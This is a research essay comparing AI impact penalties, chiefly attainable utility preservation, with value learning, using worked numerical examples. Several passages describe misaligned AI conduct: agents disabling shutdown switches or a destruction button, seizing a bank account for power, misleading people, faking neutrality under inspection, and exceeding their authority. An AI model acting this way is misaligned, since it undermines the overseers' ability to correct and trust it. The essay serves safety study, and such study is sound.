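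Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, and a shortcut across one square of lava would save 0.2. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximized expected reward would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, here −10, so it goes around the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

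In the harder experiments, the designer had no label for lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, the test maps were 5 percent lava, and the robot observed each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The robot still entered lava less often than one that optimized the written reward literally. Avoiding lava was much harder when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's output, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

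Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, since adding a constant to a reward changes its worst value without changing the preferences it represents. One option is to give the starting state the same value under every candidate reward, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. This is close to an inaction baseline. A robot planning this way will avoid unfamiliar lava, but it will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the main way to improve on this would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

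### Asking which features may change

In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, the robot learns mainly by asking the user questions. It sorts the features of its surroundings into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The other routes go through a closed door. Two of these also involve moving a box, and the longest goes around the boxes. The robot works out which features could affect its choice. It never asks about a third box or another door, because they aren't on any route it would want to take.

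If the robot may ask only one question, about two features, it picks the pair with the smallest worst-case regret. With made-up values, suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the routes that move a box 8 and 7, the long way round 4, and failing to reach the switch 0. The best choice is then to ask about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the carpet is locked and the better box route was available, so the robot gets 4 where another question would have got it 8, a regret of 4. If it asks about a box and the door instead, its regret is 10 when only the carpet is free.

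Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider the case where the robot starts with no safe plan. Their algorithm is designed to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

### Applying the four tests

The table applies the tests to these methods and to two cases of AUP. In the first, nobody will shut the agent down in response to what it does. In the second, the operators watch the agent closely and would shut it down for anything they seriously disliked.

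| Method | Supplied information | Inference | Dependence | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, random goals | None for the penalty | No | Slight | No |
| AUP, strong approval | None, but people must be ready to use the switch | Of reactions, and perhaps of preferences | Yes, for what operators notice and punish | Partly |
| Preferences from the state of the room | None directly | Yes | Yes, where Alice's behaviour left evidence | Yes |
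| Inverse reward design | The written reward and its training environment | Yes | Yes for grass, no for unforeseen lava | Partly |
| Asking about features | Direct answers | No, it stores the answers | Yes, for features it asks about | Only if the answers or the list of features are wrong |

Requiring people to supply preferences is too narrow a test for value learning. Alice gives the robot only a room, with no instructions, ratings or demonstrations. The designers do supply a list of features and a model of how the room works, but an AUP designer may also have to choose a description of the world. The test would exclude inferring Alice's preferences from her vase, even though that method infers a reward function and acts on it.

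Dependence on what people want is too broad a test for value learning. In the sushi example, an agent with an inaction baseline leaves the dish on the conveyor belt alone because it predicts that the hungry person will eat it. If she hated sushi, the agent would predict an uneaten dish, and its penalties would change. Any impact measure that predicts what people will do depends somewhat on what they want, which is why the entry for AUP with random goals is "slight" and not "none". Shah's word "substantially" excludes such cases, but he gave no threshold.

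One method can also depend on a person's values in some respects and not in others. Inverse reward design responds to Alice's views about grass. But the training environment has no lava, so she would have written the same reward even if she had loved lava, and the robot would still have avoided it. The robot avoids lava because it has learned nothing about her attitude to it. So the behaviour that makes the method safe in this example is as value-agnostic as a penalty, even though the method as a whole is value learning.

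The inference test fits the usual meaning of value learning best, and AUP with strong approval is a borderline case. The agent has to predict when people would switch it off. It might use a crude rule, such as "loud noises bring the operator", or build a detailed model of what the operator cares about. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) offers some evidence for the second possibility. In its experiments, agents trained among simulated humans came to represent those humans' preferences without being explicitly trained to. A classifier predicted those preferences better from the agent's network than from the raw state of the environment, where it scored 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The paper proposes extracting the preferences from the agent's network and using them to build a reward function.

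A designer who did that would plainly be doing value learning. An AUP agent would use the same knowledge only to keep its chance of being shut down steady. It would avoid upsetting the bucket's owner, but it would do nothing to please her, because learning what she wants gives it little reason to want the same things.

AUP with strong approval does better on shared failure than the robot that reads Alice's room. Suppose each wrongly concludes that people don't care about a vase. The room-reading robot has no other reason to spare the vase, so it walks through it. The AUP agent loses the extra penalty from the risk of shutdown, but it keeps the ordinary penalty for changing what it can do, which may be enough to protect the vase. For harms that don't alter the agent's own abilities, such as the chemical plant's waste, approval was the only protection, and a mistake about what people care about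 removes it.

Asking about features takes more information from people than any other method in the table, yet it is among the least exposed to mistakes about their values, because the robot leaves alone whatever it hasn't asked about. This protection doesn't extend to features missing from the list. Turner's warning links reliance on human preferences to shared failure, but that link mostly doesn't hold here, because the robot is cautious by default and each answer only relaxes that caution.

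So Shah's label is too strong if it rests on dependence alone. More importantly, though, he is right that an AUP agent whose safety comes mainly from approval has to judge people correctly, even if its penalty is called value-agnostic.

### Would a measure of bad impact already solve alignment?

Turner also left values out because, he argued, a robust impact measure that tracked human values would be as hard to build as an aligned agent. Such a measure would be high for changes people hate and low for changes they love, so an agent that simply minimized it would be aligned, and no separate penalty would be needed.

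Turner added in brackets that the measure must show which direction is good. Suppose an agent can cure a disease, which people would value at 8, break a vase, which they would value at −1, or do nothing. If the measure includes direction, it gives −8, 1 and 0, and an agent that minimizes it cures the disease. If it records only how much people care about each change, it gives 8, 1 and 0, and the agent does nothing. If it counts only losses, it gives 0, 1 and 0, and the agent is indifferent between curing the disease and doing nothing. The last two measures contain real information about human values and would make sensible penalties, but minimizing either one would not make an agent aligned.

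Locked features are a working example. When a user says that the robot mustn't move a box, she conveys that the box matters without saying where she wants it. A robot that aimed only to leave locked features unchanged could succeed by never moving. AUP's penalty is also lowest when the agent does nothing, however strong approval is, because the penalty treats a rise and a fall in the chance of shutdown alike. Giving the approval part a direction wouldn't help, because an agent that only minimized its chance of being shut down could disable the switch.

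Even a measure that distinguishes better changes from worse ones may fall short. The reward that the robot infers from Alice's room does this, but it is usually highest for the room as she left it, since the robot assumes she was arranging things to suit herself. Shah and colleagues noted that a robot with only this reward would often do nothing, so they tested it in combination with a task. One exception was a world with apple trees and two apples already in a basket, where the robot went on picking apples without a task reward. But the method can't recover preferences for things that human effort didn't bring about. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there regardless of what they do, so the robot would never infer that they want it.

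The other condition is that the measure be robust. An agent that maximizes the negation of a measure looks for the plan with the lowest score, and errors do the most damage at such extremes. Suppose a measure relies on people's reports of their own satisfaction. It is accurate for ordinary plans, but it gives a score of −1,000 to a plan that forces everyone to report perfect happiness. An agent with the negated measure as its goal would choose that plan over the cure. If designers instead use the measure as a penalty and count only losses, the plan gets a penalty of zero rather than a bonus. The agent then has no reason to choose it unless the plan also helps with the task.

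A measure can therefore be good enough for a penalty but useless as a goal. The gap in required accuracy shrinks as agents become more capable, because a strong planner with a badly specified task will also find harmful plans that the measure scores as harmless. A penalty meant to contain such an agent has to be accurate for every harmful plan that would serve the task, which is still demanding.

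Turner's argument holds for a measure that shows direction and stays accurate however hard it is optimized, but it gives designers no reason to avoid cruder measures that use some human preferences.

### A measure that is easier to build

Krakovna required only that an impact measure be easier to design than a general solution to value learning, not that it be value-agnostic.

She worried most that a measure with no information about values would respond mainly to things people don't care about. She expected random goals in the real world to reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would avoid this problem, but limiting its senses to a human level might also prevent it from noticing poisonous gas in a room. Turner replied, much as he had to Armstrong, that AUP's goals for the real world don't refer to the world's physical state. But an agent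 with sensors fine enough to register molecules could still have auxiliary goals about them.

Krakovna proposed two ways to meet her standard. One was to learn the penalty from the starting state, as the robot does in Alice's room. The other was to choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on generalization for the rest. She thought choosing these goals might be difficult but was unlikely to be as hard as value learning.

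The experiments in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* give her some support. The robot has to assume how long Alice had been acting before it arrived. When it assumed too long a period, it still tended to infer correctly what not to do, because a vase that survives for longer is better evidence that Alice was protecting it. But its inferences about what she wanted done got worse. If it thought she had picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she didn't care much about apples. The worlds were small, though, and the researchers supplied the features and the rules for how everything moved, so the results are only weak evidence that learning what to leave alone would still be easier in a kitchen or an office.

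By 2021 Krakovna was less sure. She said on AXRP that if designers have to learn human preferences anyway, building an impact measure isn't necessarily easier than value learning. She suggested a different benefit, which is that a reward function with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to interpret than one that mixes everything together. A designer could then inspect what the agent treats as damage separately from the task.

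### How much error a penalty can tolerate

Another middle position appears in the comments on Turner's *Reframing Impact*. One reader thought that preventing bad kinds of impact would require progress on value learning. A commenter, apparently Matthew Barnett, replied that a penalty might require less progress. He thought that optimizing a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic, but found it plausible that slightly wrong auxiliary goals would not do comparable damage.

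A small error in describing an auxiliary goal may not change what the agent does, because the agent never pursues that goal. It only checks whether the goal has become more or less attainable. In the earlier example, breaking the vase lowered the Q-value of the second auxiliary goal by 0.10, and the robot went round. If the designer describes that goal slightly wrongly and the drop is only 0.08, the penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.075 to 0.0625. The net score rises to 0.9375, still below the 0.944 for walking round. The robot behaves as before as long as the drop is more than 0.07. If the same flawed goal were the robot's task, it would search for whatever scored best under the flawed description, and a small mistake could change everything it did.

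The random goals in the grid worlds contained no information about the correct goal, yet they tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with overseers' scores and requires similarly little of the overseers. They don't have to agree on what the agent should do, as long as their scores together flag actions that depart from the cautious option.

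Barnett's point is convincing for errors of degree, but less so for omissions. If every auxiliary goal ignores the sentimental value of the water, correcting the details of each one won't protect the bucket. The errors also matter more if the agent can search for plans that damage something unlisted while leaving the listed goals unchanged. Turner agreed with the comment, but said he would later explain why the approach he found most promising needed no value learning.

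*four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a use in which the penalty and value learning work together. Designers first write a utility function that roughly matches what people would value on reflection. They then add an impact penalty as a regularizer, which in machine learning is a term that discourages extreme solutions. Here it keeps the agent away from extreme plans, where a mistake in the utility function would do the most harm. The penalty may or may not draw on human preferences, but it helps only with plans that it scores correctly and the utility function does not.

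## The case for attainable utility penalties under each answer

If impact penalties and value learning are distinct, a penalty is mainly attractive as a second safeguard. Designers could give a robot a reward learned from people, subtract an AUP penalty from it, and hope that the penalty still works when the robot has learned the wrong reward. If the two approaches overlap, designers have less reason for that hope. A penalty might still be worth having, for example to guide an agent while it is unsure what people want.

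### How often both safeguards fail

Suppose value learning fails in 20 percent of deployments, the penalty also fails in 20 percent, and serious harm happens only when both fail. Writing $V$ for a failure of value learning and $I$ for a failure of the impact penalty, the chance of harm is

$$P(V \text{ and } I) = P(V) \times P(I \mid V)$$

where $P(I \mid V)$ is how often the penalty fails in the cases where value learning has already failed. If the failures are independent, this is 20 percent, and both safeguards fail 4 percent of the time. If the penalty fails in 70 percent of those cases, both fail 14 percent of the time. Adding the penalty prevents four-fifths of the harm with independent failures, but less than a third with correlated ones.

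Testing the penalty alone wouldn't show whether its failures are correlated with those of value learning, since it fails 20 percent of the time either way. With correlated failures, it works more than 92 percent of the time when value learning has succeeded and the penalty isn't needed. Designers would have to test it in cases where the learned reward is wrong.

Classifying the penalty as an impact measure or as value learning doesn't settle how strongly its failures are correlated with the learned reward's. A penalty that relies on operators being ready to shut the robot down responds to human values, so Shah might call it value learning. But the shutdown threat fails only when nobody is watching, while the learned reward could fail for a separate reason, such as a change in the family's habits since training. A penalty built from random goals contains no information about people, yet it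 can fail together with the learned reward if both depend on the same camera. If the camera misses the vase, the robot can't learn that Alice cares about it or predict that breaking it will make any auxiliary goal less attainable.

These percentages also describe failures that happen by chance, but a capable planner searches for the plan that scores best. Suppose that 4 percent of 10,000 possible plans are harmful but both safeguards score them as harmless. If one of those 400 plans has the highest net score, the agent will choose it every time. A low rate of joint failure across ordinary plans is therefore good evidence about an agent that considers a few ordinary plans, but much weaker evidence about one that considers every possible plan.

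### Hubinger's doubt about containing a powerful agent

Turner suggested that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things, without assuming anything about that objective. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was "quite skeptical" of this use.

Hubinger's argument separates two ways training can go wrong. In a failure of outer alignment, the training objective doesn't match what people want. In a failure of inner alignment, the objective may be fine, but the trained system pursues something else. Designers normally add an impact penalty to the training objective. If the trained system doesn't pursue that objective, there is no particular reason to expect the penalty to constrain it. Hubinger allowed that the penalty might steer training towards a better system, but he thought it would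 be hard to know whether it had.

He accepted that a penalty could help with outer alignment. But he thought it would have to cover nearly everything people care about to solve that problem, and then he didn't see what it added. This is close to Turner's own argument that a measure which fully tracked human values would be as hard to build as an aligned agent. It has the same weakness, because a penalty may be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem.

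The point about inner alignment does more to weaken the case for a second safeguard, because it identifies a cause of failure that both safeguards share. Suppose value learning fails in 20 percent of deployments, half of them because training produced a system with some unrelated goal, and that the penalty always fails in those cases too. In the other half, the penalty fails independently, 20 percent of the time. Even though the penalty makes no reference to human values, both safeguards then fail in 10 + 2 = 12 percent of deployments, compared with 4 percent if their failures were fully independent.

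Designers can avoid this by applying the penalty outside the trained system. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a separate procedure rescores the actions an agent proposes. Weaker overseers used it to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent. The agent's goal matters less here because the agent doesn't choose the final action, but the overseers still have to notice what is wrong with the actions it proposes.

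Hubinger also considered inspecting a trained system's internal workings to confirm that it follows a low-impact rule. He was sceptical of that too, and thought it more promising to look for signs of corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down. Turner wasn't very excited about restraining advanced AI with impact measures either. He expected competition to push developers to cut corners on any safeguard that added cost, and slowly relaxing a penalty until a system becomes useful takes extra training time. He valued the research most for reducing confusion about ideas such as power and impact.

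### When the agent learns its objective later

The best theoretical argument for a penalty under the overlapping view comes from Turner himself. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes side-effect avoidance as an assistance game, in which an AI assistant tries to serve a person whose true reward function it doesn't know. Researchers usually study such games as a form of value learning.

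In this version, the assistant can observe the whole state of the world and has a probability distribution $D$ over the reward functions the person might have. At some random time $t$, the person tells it the true one. Until then, the person does nothing that affects the world, and the assistant can't learn more about which one is true. Turner and colleagues compare this situation to an empty restaurant where the staff expect a range of customers and should prepare before anyone orders.

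Once the assistant knows the true reward function, it should simply maximize it. The only open question is how to behave before then. Up to time $t$, the best the assistant can do about present reward is to go by the average reward function, $\bar R$. At time $t$, its prospects depend on how well it can pursue whichever objective it hears about. It should therefore choose the policy that maximizes

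$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R(s_i)\big] + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s_t)\big]\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^*_R(s_t)$ is the total reward the assistant could expect from state $s_t$ if it pursued $R$ as well as possible. The first term is the reward earned while waiting, and the second is the assistant's average ability to pursue many possible objectives, weighted by how likely each one is.

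Suppose the robot can break the vase or walk round it, and will learn its next job one step later. There is a 90 percent chance that the job doesn't involve the vase, and a 10 percent chance that the owner wants flowers displayed in it. Either job is worth 2 if the robot can do it, and the discount factor is 0.95.

| | Break the vase | Walk round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Later value if the job doesn't need the vase | 2 | 2 |
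| Later value if the owner wants flowers | 0 | 2 |
| Average later value, discounted | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| Total | 2.71 | 2.85 |

The robot walks round the vase, and would do so as long as the chance that the owner wants flowers was above about 2.6 percent. But if the robot had to wait thirty steps for its next job and earned nothing in the meantime, keeping the vase would be worth only about 0.04, which is less than the 0.05 it gains from the shortcut, so it would break the vase.

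If the person has a fixed chance $p$ of revealing the objective at each step, the problem becomes much easier to solve. The assistant can treat it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

and a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Turner and colleagues also rewrote the solution so that it resembles AUP, with the average reward function as the primary goal and a term for the abilities lost relative to inaction. The coefficient on that term is $p/(1-p)$. If the assistant has a 10 percent chance of hearing the true objective at each step, the coefficient is about 0.11. If the chance is 50 percent, it is 1. AUP's $\lambda$ is otherwise a number that designers adjust by trial and error, and this gives it a meaning: the sooner they expect to correct the agent, the more weight it should give to keeping its options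 open.

In this model, a value learner that hasn't yet learned much seems to have reason to adopt a penalty itself. Human values enter through $D$, so if the designer leaves the flowers out of it, the robot breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that $D$ is hard to specify and saw existing side-effect methods as ways to behave reasonably without getting it exactly right.

### The model rewards gains in power

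The resemblance to AUP is incomplete because the ability term in the assistance game doesn't take the absolute value of the change, so the assistant is rewarded for gaining abilities as well as penalized for losing them. Suppose the robot can also take control of the owner's bank account. This slows it down, so its reward now is only 0.90, but with the money it could do any later job better, for a value of 3. The total is 0.90 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.75, the highest of all its options. AUP would penalize the same action because it changes what the robot can do.

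Turner and colleagues warned that an agent sharing the world with people might stop them from correcting it so that it could keep pursuing its current objective, or might go where they couldn't easily reach it. Their mathematics doesn't include this problem, because the person reveals the objective at a time the agent can't affect.

So the model gives a reason to penalize losses, which protects vases, but none to penalize gains, which is the part of AUP meant to prevent a takeover. The case for penalizing gains still depends on other arguments, such as Turner's conjecture that catastrophes tend to come from seeking power. Turner and colleagues said they hadn't derived AUP or any other existing method as a solution to the game. Choosing the baseline and deciding whether to count gains remained "more of an art than a science".

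They tested whether AUP does well by the game's standard in two of the earlier grid worlds, the one with the crate and the one with the pacing person. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the agent switched to a new objective at step 10. With 1,000 random objectives, AUP scored higher than an unpenalized agent 78 percent of the time in the crate world, but only 49 percent of the time in the other, where the typical difference was close to zero. With the designers' intended objective, which deducted points for the side effect, AUP scored 472 and 495 points higher in the two worlds. With that objective reversed, so that the agent should cause the side effect, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points lower, because it had kept both possibilities open.

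They also removed the absolute value from AUP's penalty, so that the agent lost reward for net gains in ability and earned it for net losses. The agent behaved exactly as before. These worlds are therefore too simple to show how a penalty should treat gains and losses, the question the theory leaves open.

### A penalty that fades as the agent learns

Barnett also treats the penalty as a complement to value learning, suggesting that it could act as a regularizer. The penalty would be strongest at first, when the agent knows least about people's values, and the agent would help in modest ways, such as doing the laundry and the dishes. As it gathered evidence about those values, designers would phase out the penalty, until the agent could take on a job as consequential as running a company.

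Suppose a modest plan scores 5, an ambitious plan 8 and an extreme plan 20 under the agent's current estimate of human values, and their impacts are 1, 2 and 15. If the penalty coefficient is 1, the net scores are 4, 6 and 5, so the agent chooses the ambitious plan. If the coefficient is 0.5, the net scores are 4.5, 7 and 12.5, so it chooses the extreme plan. That is the right choice if the score of 20 is accurate. But unusually high scores often result from errors in the estimate, and the penalty guards against those errors even when nobody has identified them.

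Phasing out the penalty makes the safeguard depend on the agent's confidence. If the agent is wrong about human values but confident that it is right, the penalty disappears when people need it most. Designers could avoid this by letting outside evaluators decide when to lower the coefficient, though this would require a way to judge what the agent has learned. Barnett wasn't too optimistic about an AI system learning human values in full, but he thought narrower forms of value learning could still benefit from a penalty.

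He also imagined a penalty that applied only during training and testing, when an agent is most likely to have the wrong goal and its designers know least about it. Such a penalty could meet a lower standard, because the agent wouldn't have to be useful yet. It would help only if it influenced the agent's behavior during those tests, so Hubinger's doubt applies here too.

### Keeping the penalty separate

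Even if designers learn the penalty from people, keeping it separate from the rest of the reward may improve interpretability, as Krakovna tentatively suggested on AXRP.

Suppose a robot learns a single score of −0.3 for crossing a carpet. Its designer can't tell whether the score is negative because the carpet would slow the robot down or because the robot would damage it. If the robot instead learns a task score of +0.7 and a damage score of −1.0, the designer can see that the shortcut is expected to help with the task but damage the carpet. If she knows the carpet is due for replacement, she can change the damage score and leave the task score alone. This benefit depends on the robot learning to keep the two scores separate. A network might include part of the damage penalty in the task score, which would make the labels misleading.

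Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, took separation much further. His agent has five utility functions, which he ranks in order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact, according to a version of AUP
5. doing the task

The agent adds up its ranked objectives with weights that fall so steeply that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a violation of a higher one. For example, if the task utility ranges from −1 to 1 and the mildest irreversible action has an AUP penalty of 0.05, the weight on low impact must be more than 40 times the weight on the task.

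Nayebi adapted AUP for an agent that can't observe everything. If $b$ is the agent's present belief about the state of the world, $b'$ its predicted belief after an action, and $u^{(1)}$ to $u^{(k)}$ its auxiliary utilities, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big]\Big|$$

One of these utilities can be whether the off-switch works. If an action would lower the agent's confidence in the switch from 90 to 40 percent and leave four other utilities unchanged, the penalty is 0.5 / 5, or 0.1. This version assumes that the world would stay as it is if the agent did nothing. The agent then doesn't have to predict what others would do, but the assumption is poor when someone else is about to change things, for example by eating the sushi.

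Nayebi proved that an agent that maximizes the weighted sum in a one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. For longer tasks, he proved an upper limit on the chance of a violation when the agent has learned the five functions imperfectly. The limit is proportional to the error and grows quickly with the length of the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, one of the terms that multiply the error is about 170 for a task of 100 steps and about 2.3 million for a task of 1,000. Unless the error is tiny, the limit for a long task exceeds 100 percent and so provides no guarantee.

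Nayebi's strict ranking also changes the penalty's role, because no reward can outweigh it. In ordinary AUP, a large enough reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs. Nayebi counts any step with a nonzero impact penalty as a violation, so his agent could make an omelette only if the auxiliary utilities didn't depend on eggs.

This design is compatible with either answer to whether impact measures and value learning are distinct. Nayebi suggests that the task utility could be an ordinary score learned from human feedback, so value learning and AUP would operate side by side, with AUP ranked higher. He argues that current training methods merge all their norms into one learned number and therefore can't guarantee that safety will take priority when norms conflict. His own guarantee holds only to the extent that each of the five functions is accurate. The problems he lists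 as remaining include choosing the weights automatically and extending the AUP signal from short chats to agents that use tools for hours.

### Checking whether a system favours some goals

Hubinger thought that research on impact measures could be "extremely helpful" for inspecting AI systems rather than restraining them. He wanted to divide a system into an objective, which reflects somebody's values, and an optimization procedure, which works out how to achieve whatever objective it receives. If the procedure serves all objectives about equally well, people only need to check the objective.

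He called such a procedure value-neutral. To measure this, give the procedure $f$ each objective $y$ from a set $Y$, and calculate how much better that objective does than it would if the system did nothing:

$$\text{neutrality}(f,Y)=\text{stdev}\big\{V_y(f(y))-V_y(\text{no-op})\;:\;y\in Y\big\}$$

Here $f(y)$ is the policy that the procedure finds for $y$, and $V_y$ measures how well a policy achieves $y$, on a scale that makes different objectives comparable. A standard deviation of zero means that every objective gains the same amount.

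AUP works with similar differences but averages their sizes. Suppose one system improves three objectives by 0.30 each, while another improves them by 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. The average change is 0.30 for both, so averaging gives them the same score. Hubinger's measure gives the first system a score of zero and the second about 0.16.

The difference matters because some human goals are easier to specify than others. Imagined at scale, the second system could work for everybody, with a copy for each person, and gain 0.50 on selling more goods but only 0.10 on living well. The world would then shift towards selling goods, even though each copy did what its owner asked. This is a version of Christiano's worry that people could lose control of the future gradually. An impact penalty on each agent does little to prevent this shift, but a test for neutrality could give a warning.

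The test still depends on people's values through the choice of the set $Y$. If $Y$ leaves out living well, the test won't show how badly the system serves it. Hubinger presented the formula as a starting point and hoped that later work could remove the need for a set containing every value people care about.

Commenters raised other difficulties. Including impossible goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, produces a large spread even for a system that most people would call neutral. One commenter suspected that a deceptive system might make itself appear neutral during the check. Hubinger replied that the measure concerns the algorithm inside the system, not its outputs, but agreed that the trick was still possible if the system planned beyond its immediate task. Another commenter doubted that a system's objective could be cleanly separated from the way it optimizes. If it can't,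 as may well be the case for a large neural network, the test can't be applied.

### Protecting people's abilities directly

AUP limits changes in the agent's own abilities, so it can miss harms like the chemical plant's pollution. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead measures what people can achieve. It builds on *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposed an earlier version of the idea.

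In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want. The AI system estimates $C_g$, the person's chance of reaching each possible goal $g$, with a discount for delay. It then combines these chances into a measure of the person's power, in bits:

$$I=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

A person who can reach any one of four goals with certainty has a power of 2 bits. Squaring gives more weight to goals that people can reach reliably.

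Suppose each person downstream has one goal that is already satisfied and a 0.9 chance of reaching each of four others. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, each person's power is about 2.1 bits. If the pollution lowers those four chances to 0.2, that power falls to about 0.2 bits. AUP's penalty is zero because the plant robot's own abilities haven't changed.

The measure of total human power gives extra weight to people who have little. With one setting of its inequality parameter, taking away a person's only bit of power can't be justified by any increase for three others who also started with one bit. The system favours actions that raise total human power over the long run, but it doesn't always choose the action with the highest score, because that score may come from an error in the measure.

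This method doesn't try to learn what people want. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a system can be both safe and useful without knowing this, which is almost exactly what Shah doubted. But the system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave if they had each one. That is far more information about people than AUP requires, and designers would probably get much of it by observing people. Errors in this information could also affect a learned reward.

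The method can also lead to behavior that AUP was designed to avoid. In a simplified model, Heitzig and Potham found that their robot would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. AUP would heavily penalize disabling that button. They also expect that the robot might sometimes mislead people about each other to help them coordinate, and might gain more power than the people it was empowering.

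It might be slow to obey as well. Heitzig and Potham's robot has a weak version of the incentive to knock the sushi off the conveyor belt. It may ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, partly because waiting leaves the person with a choice for longer. It eventually obeys, since a person whose orders have no effect can't achieve much. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once.

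Choosing whose power the system protects is a value judgment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment, meaning how much that person's actions influence what happens next, in grid worlds shared with a bystander. In 27 to 96 percent of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Similarly, an office scheduling assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, so that nobody else can plan.

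The percentages describe small, crowded worlds in which the bystander never adapts. But changing the assistant's objective in the same worlds greatly changed the rate, so the layout alone didn't determine the result. Yang and colleagues point out that AUP would tend to miss the harm because the penalty concerns the agent's own ability to pursue goals. A state can also remain reachable while the bystander loses all influence over whether it comes about.

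Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise directly relevant to the dispute between Shah and Turner. Their formula counts every possible goal equally, but a system could give more weight to the goals it has come to think people have. It would protect people's options in general if it learned nothing, and serve their actual goals as an ordinary assistant would if it became certain of them. Designers could choose any point in between by setting how fast the system learns and forgets, and there is no obvious point at which protecting options becomes value learning.

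### Penalties in current practice

Designers who want to use a penalty still have to choose its baseline, its measure of deviation and its strength, which made the early versions difficult. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) identified all three choices as practical problems.

Kovalenko and Redchych observe that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems, not during training. The penalties tried in training tend to be more specific than AUP's. *RLVP* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for the outcome of a task and penalizes it for breaking rules along the way. The rules include checking that conditions are right before acting, reading a record before changing it, and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned simulated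 administration and customer-service tasks but broke such rules in nearly every run. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and success remained high. On a harder test, the penalty reduced harmful actions about sixfold, although the small model used rarely completed the task with or without it.

These rules are instructions from people about which steps are wrong, so the method is closer to asking about locked features than to preserving random goals. It works because a program can check each rule. A rule that the agent must read records before changing them won't help when the harm comes from changing the wrong record. These experiments don't show whether any AI company trains its commercial models with an attainable utility penalty.

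Reports from 2026 of agents exceeding their authority, such as the SABench results on ambiguous requests, suggest that restraint learned from people is still unreliable. Training on mistakes may not be enough. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained models with negative examples, none learned to ask, in unfamiliar tasks, which contact the user meant. A penalty can discourage the wrong action without teaching the agent what to do instead. A value-agnostic penalty wouldn't prevent mistakes like forwarding the wrong email either. It could help more when an agent exceeds its authority by gaining something it can use later, such as a password or access to another computer.
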